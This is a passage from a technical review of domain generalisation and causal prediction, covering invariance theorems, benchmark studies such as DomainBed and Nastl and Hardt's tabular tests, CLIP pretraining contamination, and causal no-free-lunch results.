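The data are enough to identify the right predictor under the original condition, but not under the weaker one. In the test environment, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for the digit-only predictor, about 0.3 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical method. All three would assign the same labels, since 0.96 and 0.29 are both positive, so only the confidence of the predictions suffers in this example. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these error rates,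 the practical method and ordinary training did about equally badly in the test environment.

Even the original condition does not always lead to the lowest worst-case risk. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that both have a stable relation to the label, and a predictor that uses either one alone meets the condition. The method picks the predictor based on the second feature because it has the lower risk in every training environment. But that predictor has a higher worst-case risk than the first, because the second feature varies less in some other environments and the predictor's risk is higher there.

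They also asked when invariance in training carries over to new environments. Suppose a single number, such as the share of wrong colours, describes each environment. If the probabilities are analytic functions of this number, meaning that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough for the original condition when there are finitely many possible inputs. Continuity alone is not enough. In one of their examples, the data change continuously with the number, and the learner sees every environment in a quarter of the range but still cannot tell which relations hold in the rest.

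### Two auxiliary environments

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna and Locatello, May 2026) proves that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, can be enough to find an entire causal graph, however many variables it has. Earlier results for general nonlinear mechanisms either needed more environments as the number of variables grew or assumed normally distributed noise.

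The proof finds the variables that have no effects, removes one of them and repeats the search on the rest. Let p₀ be the probability density of the data in the base environment, and p₁ and p₂ the densities in the auxiliary ones. For each variable xᵢ, calculate

Rᵢ = ∂/∂xᵢ [log p₀(x) − log p₁(x)] ÷ ∂/∂xᵢ [log p₀(x) − log p₂(x)].

Under the theorem's assumptions, a variable has no effects exactly when its R is independent of all the other variables.

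To see why, suppose altitude is determined by the noise term N₁, and temperature by altitude and N₂. Three countries have the same physics but different distributions of both noise terms. At a fixed altitude, any difference in temperature comes only from N₂. The numerator and denominator of the fraction for temperature are therefore each a factor from the physical mechanism times a factor from the change in N₂'s distribution. The mechanism's factor is the same in both and cancels, which is why the proof needs two auxiliary environments. The remaining ratio depends only on N₂, which is independent of altitude.

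The fraction for altitude does not simplify in this way. At a fixed temperature, a different altitude implies different values of both N₁ and N₂, so the fraction combines the two and depends on temperature. We can therefore identify temperature as the effect. Repeating the calculation in a larger system gives a causal order, and the graph follows from that order.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

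- The graph has no cycles, no hidden variable affects two or more of the observed ones, and the way examples enter the data does not depend on their values.
- Every mechanism is the same in all three environments, and only the distributions of the noise terms differ.
- The noise terms are independent of each other, and a smooth, invertible function connects them to the observed variables.
- Variables that are connected in the graph do not appear independent through an exact cancellation, a condition known as faithfulness.
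- The distribution of every noise term changes between environments, and the changes in the two auxiliary environments do not line up in a special way that would hide an effect.

Montagna and Locatello show that such an alignment is a rare coincidence in a broad class of models. They acknowledge that requiring every noise term to shift is more demanding, especially for large graphs. Invariant causal prediction instead needs the noise in Y to stay the same, so the same data cannot satisfy both methods' assumptions about Y.

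The theorem does not contradict the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Their learner receives only a scrambled mixture of the features, as with pixels, whereas Montagna and Locatello assume that the data contain the causal variables themselves. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the relation between the label and the spurious features also changes, but the theorem assumes that it does not. The theorem would not apply to the example with X₁ and X₂ if g changed from 1 to 2, since that alters a mechanism.

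Under the same assumptions, the three environments also determine the mechanisms, up to a relabelling of the noise. Montagna and Locatello conclude that a learner can predict the effects of interventions and what would have happened in a particular case had somebody acted differently. Knowing the mechanisms does not always give a fixed rule for predicting Y in a new environment. For example, if Y is its cause multiplied by a noise term, the average of Y for a given value of the cause changes when the average noise changes.

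They tested an algorithm based on the proof on artificial data with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 examples per environment. They measured error as the share of the graph's arrows that the estimated causal order would rule out, which averages about one half for a random order. The algorithm's error was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20. Four established methods, designed for data from a single environment, did no better than a random order. Using five or seven environments instead of three did not clearly improve the results, as the theorem would suggest.

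The algorithm has not yet been tested on real data, where hidden common causes are hard to rule out. Montagna and Locatello show that a user can at least detect from the data when some noise terms have not shifted. They leave open how much of the graph three environments still determine in that case.

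## Tests of causal and invariant predictors on real data

The guarantees for causal and invariant predictors rest on assumptions that training data cannot confirm, such as the assumption that the mechanism that produces the label will be the same in the next environment. How much these predictors help depends on how often such assumptions hold. Since 2020, researchers have tested how much they help by training them in some real environments and measuring their accuracy in others. They usually compare the results with those of ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average error.

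### DomainBed

In domain generalisation, a learner receives labelled data from several environments and none from the test environment. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for this task, but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialised methods and ordinary training on the same tests. Its software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets. One of these, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object.

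Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held back one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. In the held-back environments, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 67.0%, the best specialised method 67.2% and invariant risk minimisation 66.0%.

Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, for example by cropping them or altering their colours. They acknowledge that other methods might gain as much from the same techniques. Augmentation also adds a structural assumption, because anyone who alters colours at random assumes that colour does not determine the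 label.

Most methods have settings that the user must choose, such as the weight of the penalty in invariant risk minimisation. For a new environment, this choice needs an assumption of its own. The table shows average accuracy under three ways of choosing, for all seven collections and for Colored MNIST alone. (Each of the three Colored MNIST environments served as the test in turn, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

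| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all collections | Invariant risk minimisation, all collections | Best specialised method, all collections | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the others | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
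| Labelled examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Validating a model on held-out examples from the training environments works well only if the test environment resembles those environments. Validating on one left-out training environment at a time assumes that the training and test environments come from the same source. Validating on labelled test examples requires neither assumption, but a real user would not have those examples, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid way to compare methods.

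Invariant risk minimisation has a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when its settings are chosen using labelled test examples. This is probably because a network that relies on colour does well on held-out training images, so choosing by those images favours the settings that remove colour least. On the other six datasets, ordinary training was about 1.8 points ahead even when settings were chosen using test labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They add that every method, including ordinary training, assumes some relation between training and test data that nobody can test in advance.

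### Later benchmarks

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found a similar result on medical data. Specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the researchers added an extremely strong spurious feature and reversed it in the test environment. In that setting, ordinary training did worse than chance. The specialised methods did better, but still much worse than ordinary training on data without the added feature.

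The best method also depends on the kind of shift. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates shifts that bring in new kinds of input from shifts that change how existing features relate to the label. Methods that did well on one group of benchmarks had limitations on the other. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excelled on artificial tasks lost much of their accuracy on WILDS, a collection of ten data sets from applications such as satellite imaging and the study of tissue samples.

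Some newer methods do beat ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation and 87.3% for the best method, which sends each input to specialised parts of the network. This 3.5-point lead over ordinary training would fall to 1.6 points against the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with ordinary training in 2020. The lead also comes from the photographs, paintings and cartoons, because on sketches the best method scored 76.7% and ordinary training 77.1%.

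### Sixteen tasks with known causes

The methods in DomainBed have to find stable features in images by themselves, so they may have failed because they found the wrong features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly. They used tabular data about people, in which each column has a plain meaning and a person can judge whether it causes the label. Their 16 tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and include predicting who has diabetes, who votes and which patients die in hospital.

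They sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the label and the reverse is hard to argue for. A wider group, the "arguably causal" features, also included those that plausibly influence the label and those where the influence may run both ways. In five tasks they called some features anti-causal, meaning that the label almost certainly influences them and not the reverse.

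In the diabetes task, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people may change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure was anti-causal. The environments were different racial groups. The table gives the number of features in some of the tasks.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
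|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | None |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including decision-tree methods, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings for each kind and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from 42,000 models.

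In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the test environments, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

In most tasks, accuracy in a new environment fell by about the same amount with all the features as with only the arguably causal ones. In seven tasks, it fell by significantly less with all the features. A smaller fall might still make a causal predictor worth having, but this happened only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave everyone the most common label.

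Used alone, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the test environment. The most surprising result was that adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the test environment in all five tasks.

Automatic methods did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm for finding causes classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which seems to reverse cause and effect.

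Nastl and Hardt expected to have misclassified some features, so they trained another 460,000 models to check whether this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal group one at a time, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Their result held with one clear exception. In a task that predicts whether pupils answer a question correctly, removing the feature that records which skill the question tests improved accuracy in new environments. That skill is surely a cause of the answer, so the exception does not support causal selection.

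One explanation Nastl and Hardt offer is that the environments may differ only in how often each combination of features occurs. The best classifier for one environment is then also the best for the others, and leaving out any feature can only lose information. This assumes covariate shift for the full set of features. Another is that causal relations vary between places. They mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

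### Were the causal features stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that these experiments do not meet the theory's conditions. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's charts of how much each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, and chose three tasks where the causal features had done especially badly.

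Many features classed as causal had some of the least stable relations to the label, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty seeing in a task about public health insurance. Many of the other features had relations that changed little or not at all. A model that used all the features could rely on these stable relations, so its success is unsurprising.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the unstable features either were not causes of the label or shared hidden causes with it. For example, people born in the same place may have moved for different reasons that also affect their incomes. A feature judged on its own could also be unstable because its effect depends on another feature. A fire needs both heat and fuel, so the relation between heat and fires differs between a forest and a desert, even though fires start in the same way in both. A predictor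 without information about fuel would still fail when moved from one to the other.

They also ran an experiment on artificial data from the equation

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and a and b are fixed. They trained on data with s = 1. With s still at 1 in the test, the model with all the features won, and with s = −1 the model with only x won.

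The result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose r is a single feature, independent of x, with b = 1, and that r and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. With enough data, the model with all the features has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the causal model has 1 + s². The errors are 1 and 2 at s = 1, and 5 and 2 at s = −1. The causal model has the lower error only when s is below one half, so a moderate shift is not enough to make it the better choice, as in the earlier example with one cause and one effect.

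The experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because the researchers decided in advance that the non-causal relation would reverse. It is also a slightly odd illustration because, as written, r appears in the equation for y just as a cause would, so a change in s could equally represent a change in y's own mechanism.

Nastl and Hardt showed that, on common tabular datasets about people, restricting a model to likely causes of the outcome lowers its accuracy and does not make it more stable. They note that this does not contradict the theory, whose assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. The theory's guarantee requires every direct cause, and their strictest selection for predicting death in hospital kept five of 7,491 features, which are very unlikely to include them all.

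Machlanski and colleagues have made it plausible that the theorem's premises failed in three of the tasks, in which case those results do not contradict it. They have not shown that better-chosen causes would have predicted best, and neither paper contains a real data set on which a purely causal predictor did best. The reply is also little help to someone who must choose features before seeing the test environment, because its charts of unstable relations use data from that environment. One can check stability among the training environments, but invariant causal prediction already does this, and it rarely found anything.

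### When accuracy rises together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on data like the training data also had higher accuracy under shift. This held across different model designs, settings and amounts of training, in many data sets, including everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. If spurious features were a common problem, models that exploit them should instead do well in training environments and badly elsewhere. The relation between the two accuracies was weaker for some artificial distortions of images and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

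This pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", appears to favour ordinary training, because anything that improves in-distribution accuracy also improves out-of-distribution accuracy. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that such benchmarks lack the shifts that matter.

In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour does better than one based on the digit on the training data but far worse on the test data. If colour were as reliable in the test data as in training, the colour rule would do better on both, and the benchmark would give no reason to avoid it. Salaudeen et al. concluded earlier, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that a reliable test needs non-causal relations that reverse or become much weaker in the new environment.

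Most of the leading data sets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They recommend using the few that do not, and suggest that future benchmarks use natural interventions such as a pandemic. This is sound advice for testing whether a method ignores spurious features, but benchmarks chosen because they lack accuracy on the line cannot show how often it is absent in practice. If an application resembles the benchmarks with accuracy on the line, ordinary training remains the better choice.

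The pattern also depends on label quality. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers added wrong labels to the training data for coloured digits and satellite images. With enough wrong labels, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy under shift. For the satellite images, the usual pattern returned if they stopped training before the networks memorised the wrong labels.

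### Failures hidden in the average

A positive relation overall can hide a negative one for many test examples. Suppose a change to a model lowers its accuracy by 1 point for 77% of patients and raises it by 10 points for the rest. Its overall accuracy then rises by about 1.5 points.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. For each data set they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then looked for the set of examples on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with accuracy in the training environments, and checked the result on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest sets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

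| Data set | Test examples | Largest set with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, tested on sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

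For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all patients and −0.60 over the selected ones. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random sets of the same size and was near zero for the examples that models most often got wrong, so the selected examples are not simply the hardest ones.

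A search for negative correlations tends to find them, so the check on new models is important. The correlation weakened but stayed negative when those models also had a different design. However, the search does not identify the features responsible, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues could seldom describe what the selected images had in common. A user also would not know in advance which patients belong to the affected group. The small share for PACS suggests that this popular benchmark is poorly suited to showing the benefits of invariance.

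Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with pretrained models that match images to text, without training them further on these data sets. The correlations on the selected examples were strongly positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against treating this as robustness, because such a model might have already seen both the original training and test sets, or neither.

### Have pretrained models seen the test conditions?

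The best known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of images and captions from the web. Earlier networks trained on photographs did badly on sketches and paintings, but CLIP does well on them. This may be because it learned features that carry over from photographs, or because it learned from the many sketches and paintings on the web.

To find out, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed those images and retrained the model (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, as renditions (such as drawings, paintings and simple graphics) or as ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. They set a strict threshold, and in a check 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed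 misplaced images from the standard test sets. The table compares CLIP models trained from scratch on equal numbers of images.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When renditions were removed from its training data, the model lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. The accuracy ratio between the filtered and unfiltered models was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. An earlier study had removed only near-copies of the test images and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images left in that study were renditions,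 which could explain its result.

Some generalisation remains, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of possible labels, although the filter may have missed a few renditions. A model that had seen more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The experiments do not cover the largest training sets in use, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result there because the ratio was steady.

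Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied CLIP-type models trained further on the source environments of five DomainBed collections. The similarity of a test image to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data only weakly predicted final accuracy. How closely the model matched the image to its correct label before the further training was a much better predictor. They removed test images with very low scores on this measure, many of which had wrong labels, and divided the rest by score.

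| Model | Accuracy on well-matched images | Accuracy on poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL, which aligns features across environments | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained model | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

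Accuracy drops between the columns partly because the poorly matched images are harder. Even training on the test environment, which gives the upper limit, produced lower accuracy on them. But CLIPood, the best single method, is about 6 points below that limit on well-matched images and 19 points below it on poorly matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and add few new features that generalise.

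CLIPood, a specialised method, beats ordinary training by 10 points or more in both columns. It does this by preserving what a model learned from very varied data, which is a different source of advantage from the one the causal theory proposes. CORAL, which looks for what the training environments have in common, did slightly worse than ordinary training.

These results also make the standard benchmarks harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, because their environments are not well separated and may overlap with pretraining data. Whether a model generalises to a domain or has already seen it matters when users need predictions for conditions missing from the pretraining data. The model then needs a suitable bias, as did the pretrained models that Aguilar and colleagues tested outside a training window. The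 distinction makes no difference to a user who only needs to classify sketches with a model that has seen millions of them.

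## Causal counterparts of the no-free-lunch theorems

Benchmarks can show how often a method fails in a new environment, but not whether any method could have succeeded with the same training data. Several theorems address that question when the shift is an intervention, and some researchers call such results causal versions of the no-free-lunch theorems. Most of these theorems show that different worlds can produce the same training data yet need different predictions, rather than ranking algorithms.

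### Seeing and doing

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) divides questions about a system into three layers. Questions about seeing concern observations, such as how many of the patients who take a drug survive. Questions about doing concern interventions, such as how many would survive if everyone were given the drug. Questions about imagining concern what would have happened under different circumstances, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

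The causal hierarchy theorem applies to acyclic structural causal models with finitely many observed variables, each taking finitely many values. For almost every such model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions about the higher layers unanswered. "Almost every" means that if a model's probabilities were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

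In the paper's main example, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Resistance causes high blood pressure in 95% of them, and no other patients have it. Doctors prescribe a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the others. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. All other patients die with the drug, and 30% survive without it.

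In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks helpful because doctors give it mainly to resistant patients.

A different model fits the same records. In it, doctors give the drug to a random 29% of patients, the drug often raises blood pressure, and the drug and blood pressure together determine the chance of survival. With suitable probabilities, every combination of treatment, blood pressure and survival is as common in this model as in the other.

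| Share of patients who survive | Doctors treat high blood pressure | Doctors treat at random |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who took the drug | 74% | 74% |
| Among those who did not | 32% | 32% |
| If everyone takes the drug | 25% | 74% |
| If nobody takes the drug | 40% | 32% |

A hospital that treats everyone is a new environment, so predicting survival there is also a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation. None of the inputs are new, because the training data include treated patients with and without high blood pressure. But a rule that predicts that every treated patient will survive could be right 25% or 74% of the time there, and it would be impossible to tell which even with unlimited records from the old hospital.

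A randomised trial would show how the drug affects survival, and some causal knowledge would also be enough. If an analyst knows that doctors decide whom to treat by blood pressure alone, and that the drug does not affect blood pressure, the analyst can compare treated and untreated patients within each blood-pressure group. Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% of the treated and 70% of the untreated survive. In the other group, the figures are about 2% and 31%. Weighting the groups by their size gives the correct overall survival rates, 25% with the drug and 40% without it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe general rules for such calculations, which start from a diagram showing which variables affect which others.

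Experiments do not settle counterfactual questions about what would have happened under a different treatment. In the model where doctors treat high blood pressure, about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have survived with the drug. No trial could measure this figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

### One predictor for every world that fits

A user who only wants good predictions may not need to know the effect of every intervention. Christiansen and colleagues, who also studied when the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk, worked out when training data are enough to find a predictor with nearly the lowest worst-case risk. Their model allows for hidden causes:

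X := g(A) + h₂(H, noise)

Y := f(X) + h₁(H, noise).

For example, X could be the price of ice cream on a given day and Y the number of cones sold. H is hidden demand, which rises in hot weather and leads sellers to charge more. A is the cost of milk, which affects sales only through the price. The causal function f describes how sales respond when somebody changes the price. Because H affects both price and sales, f(x) can differ from the average sales on days when the price is x, and that average can change between environments.

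The definition of successful generalisation starts from a class of possible models. Take all the models M in the class that produce the observed training distribution. The data permit generalisation to a set of interventions if, for every ε > 0, there is a single predictor for which

worst-case risk in M − lowest possible worst-case risk in M ≤ ε

in every one of those models. The seller cannot tell the models apart, so the same predictor has to be nearly optimal in all of them. It may still make large errors, as long as no other predictor would do much better.

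A simple case fails this test. Let X be price and Y be sales, both measured as deviations from their averages, and suppose the data show two independent normal variables, each with variance 2. These data could arise if price has no effect on sales. They could also arise if X = A + H and Y = −X + 2H, where H is demand, A is another influence on price, and the two are independent normal variables with variance 1. In the second case a higher price reduces sales, but sellers charge more when demand is strong, and the two effects cancel exactly in the data.

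If a regulator then fixes the price at 5 above the average, expected sales stay the same in the first world and fall by 5 in the second. A seller who has seen only prices and sales can do no better than predict a fall of 2.5, which adds 6.25 to the lowest possible squared error in both worlds. Data on the cost of milk would let the seller distinguish the two worlds. When expensive milk raises the price, sales stay the same in the first world and fall in the second. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

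### Inside and outside the range of the data

Even a seller who knows f needs some limit on what the interventions can do. Christiansen and colleagues allow interventions that cut the link between price and hidden demand, as when a regulator sets prices by lottery, and interventions that leave demand's influence on price unchanged, as when the government adds a tax to every price.

If the set includes a lottery, f itself has the lowest worst-case risk. For a tax of one euro, the seller can work out what each past day would have looked like. A day with a price of 2 euros and sales of 80 cones becomes a day with a price of 3 euros and sales of

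80 + f(3) − f(2).

Subtracting f(2) from 80 leaves the contribution of that day's hidden demand and noise. The tax does not change this contribution, so adding f(3) to it gives the new sales. Repeating this for every day gives the whole distribution under the tax, and the seller can fit the best predictor to it.

The calculation uses f only at the old and new prices. If sellers have often charged 3 euros before, training data that identify f over the range of past prices are enough. If nobody has ever charged more than 2.50, the data contain no information about f(3), and the seller needs an assumption about the shape of f.

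Christiansen and colleagues show that generalisation beyond the training range is possible if any two functions in the class that agree over that range agree everywhere. This holds for straight lines, polynomials of a fixed degree, and smooth functions that continue in a straight line beyond the range. If the class contains every continuous function, generalisation is impossible. For every predictor and every number c, some model with the same training distribution gives that predictor a worst-case risk at least c above the lowest possible.

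A limit on how steep f can be gives an approximate guarantee. Suppose sales never change by more than K cones per euro, and no new price is more than δ euros from the training range. If the seller picks any function that obeys the same limit and equals f within the range, the two functions can move apart by at most 2K per euro outside it, so they differ by at most 2Kδ at any new price. If all the interventions cut the link with hidden demand, the excess squared error is at most 4K²δ². With K = 20 and δ = 0.5, this bound is 400, equivalent to a difference of 20 cones. The bound is larger for sets of interventions that also include taxes or similar changes.

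Interventions can also change the cost of milk. The seller then has to know g, which gives the average price at each cost. The table lists the sufficient conditions next to the related impossibility results.

| What the intervention changes | New prices | Enough for generalisation | Impossible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, by lottery or tax | Within the past range | Data identify f over past prices | Prices start to depend on hidden demand in a new way |
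| Price, by lottery or tax | Beyond it | The same, plus an assumption about the shape of f | f can be any continuous function |
| Cost of milk | Within the past range | Data identify f over past prices, and g at every cost that can occur | g can be any continuous function and the cost takes new values |
| Cost of milk | Beyond it | The same, plus an assumption about the shape of f | The same |

A new dependence of price on demand causes trouble if, for example, sellers begin to set the price at exactly twice the hidden demand H. The scale of H cannot be determined from past data, because a hidden variable with twice the spread and half the effect would produce the same data. That scale now determines how much can be inferred about demand from a high price. The best predictor therefore differs between models that fit the past data equally well, even if the seller knows f.

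The result about new milk costs holds even if f is a straight line. At an unseen cost, the price could be anything. A predictor with the wrong slope makes errors that grow with the price, so its risk can exceed the lowest possible risk by an arbitrarily large amount. The causal function has the same risk at any price, but it doesn't use the information about demand contained in the price, and in some of the models another predictor does clearly better. So no single predictor is close to the best in all the models.

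The conditions in the table are sufficient but not always necessary. Anchor regression, for example, finds the best linear predictor for a limited set of shifts even when the data do not identify f.

### Why one independence constraint is not enough

Many methods for domain generalisation apply the same constraint to every data set. Some require the learned features to be unrelated to the environment, and others require this only among examples with the same label. Invariant risk minimisation is based on the idea that the label should be unrelated to the environment given the features. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no fixed constraint of this type suits every shift.

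Their theorem concerns attributes that influence the input but do not cause the label, such as the colour of a digit. The right constraint depends on why an attribute correlates with the label. For example, a program might tell sick plants from healthy ones in photographs. A plant is sick if it has an infection, which causes spots on the leaves, or if its roots are dry. Half of the plants have an infection and, independently, half have dry roots.

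In one garden, dryness makes the soil pale and the plants sick, so pale soil and sickness have a common cause. In another, the soil always looks the same, but the gardener puts a red tag on 90% of sick plants and 10% of healthy ones, so sickness causes the tags. Other soils may darken when dry and other gardeners may tag healthy plants, so neither sign is reliable elsewhere and the program should rely on the spots.

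| Plants | Infected, among all plants | Infected, among sick plants |
|---|---|---|
| Pale soil | 50% | 50% |
| Dark soil | 50% | 100% |
| Red tag | 64% | 67% |
| No tag | 17% | 67% |

In the garden with pale soil, spots are unrelated to soil colour among all plants but related to it among sick ones, because a sick plant in dark soil does not have dry roots and so must have an infection. In the garden with tags, spots are related to the tags among all plants but not among sick ones. A method that always requires independence among all plants would therefore reject the spots in the second garden, and one that always requires independence within each label would reject them in the first.

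Kaur and colleagues state the theorem for predictors that have equal risk in every environment. For any algorithm that uses a single independence constraint, there is a data set from which it cannot learn such a predictor, even if there is only one attribute. Within the family of causal graphs that the paper considers, a user can choose a suitable constraint by knowing only the type of relation between label and attribute, not the full graph. This requirement is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

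Kaur and colleagues built a method that takes this information from the user. On coloured digits, its accuracy in the new environment was 70.4%, compared with 50.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 30.9% for ordinary training. It had an advantage over both because it was given the colours and their relation to the label. A more informative test, on images of toys whose lighting correlated with their category, changed only the constraint. Accuracy was 85.4% with the correct constraint and between 72.7% and 79.7% with three incorrect ones.

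The user's causal knowledge is hard to replace with data. If the causal features also vary in frequency between environments, the training data cannot show whether the label causes an attribute, shares a cause with it, or correlates with it because of how people selected the examples. The correct constraints are necessary for equal risk but not sufficient, because an unrecorded attribute may still influence the predictions.

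### Bounds when several answers remain possible

Even if many models fit the data, an analyst can calculate a predictor's worst-case risk across them. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, start from a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ between the training environments and the new one. They find the tightest possible upper bound on the predictor's risk in the new environment by searching all the models that agree with the diagram and the training data for the one in which that risk is highest.

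The search is feasible because hidden influences matter only through their effect on the observed variables. If a yes-or-no label has one yes-or-no cause, its noise can only select one of four rules: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite of the cause. The probabilities of such rules fully describe the effect of the hidden influences, however complicated those influences are. For larger systems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to approximate the mechanisms.

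They also train classifiers by finding the worst environment for the current classifier, adding data from it to the training set, and repeating. On coloured digits, the resulting classifier had a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible. The worst-case error was about 95% with ordinary training and 65% with invariant risk minimisation. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not direct, because the new method received a diagram in which only the colour mechanism could change.

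The best predictor under such a diagram does not always use the causes of the label. In one example, ten yes-or-no features determine the label, except that chance reverses it 20% of the time. The causal predictor is therefore wrong 20% of the time in every environment. Another feature copies the label 90% of the time and otherwise copies an unreliable feature. If that copying mechanism never changes, this feature is wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever happens to the other features. It therefore predicts the label better than all the causes together, although it is an effect of the label.

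*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang) assumes a linear system with hidden influences but doesn't require a diagram. One can learn the causal coefficients from the training environments only in the directions in which the features shifted. For example, if the ice-cream seller's price has shifted but spending on advertising never has, the seller may know only that the effect of advertising lies between −4 and 4 cones per unit.

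A predictor that gives advertising a weight of b can then be wrong about its effect by as much as 4 + |b|. If later shifts in advertising have a mean square of s, they add up to

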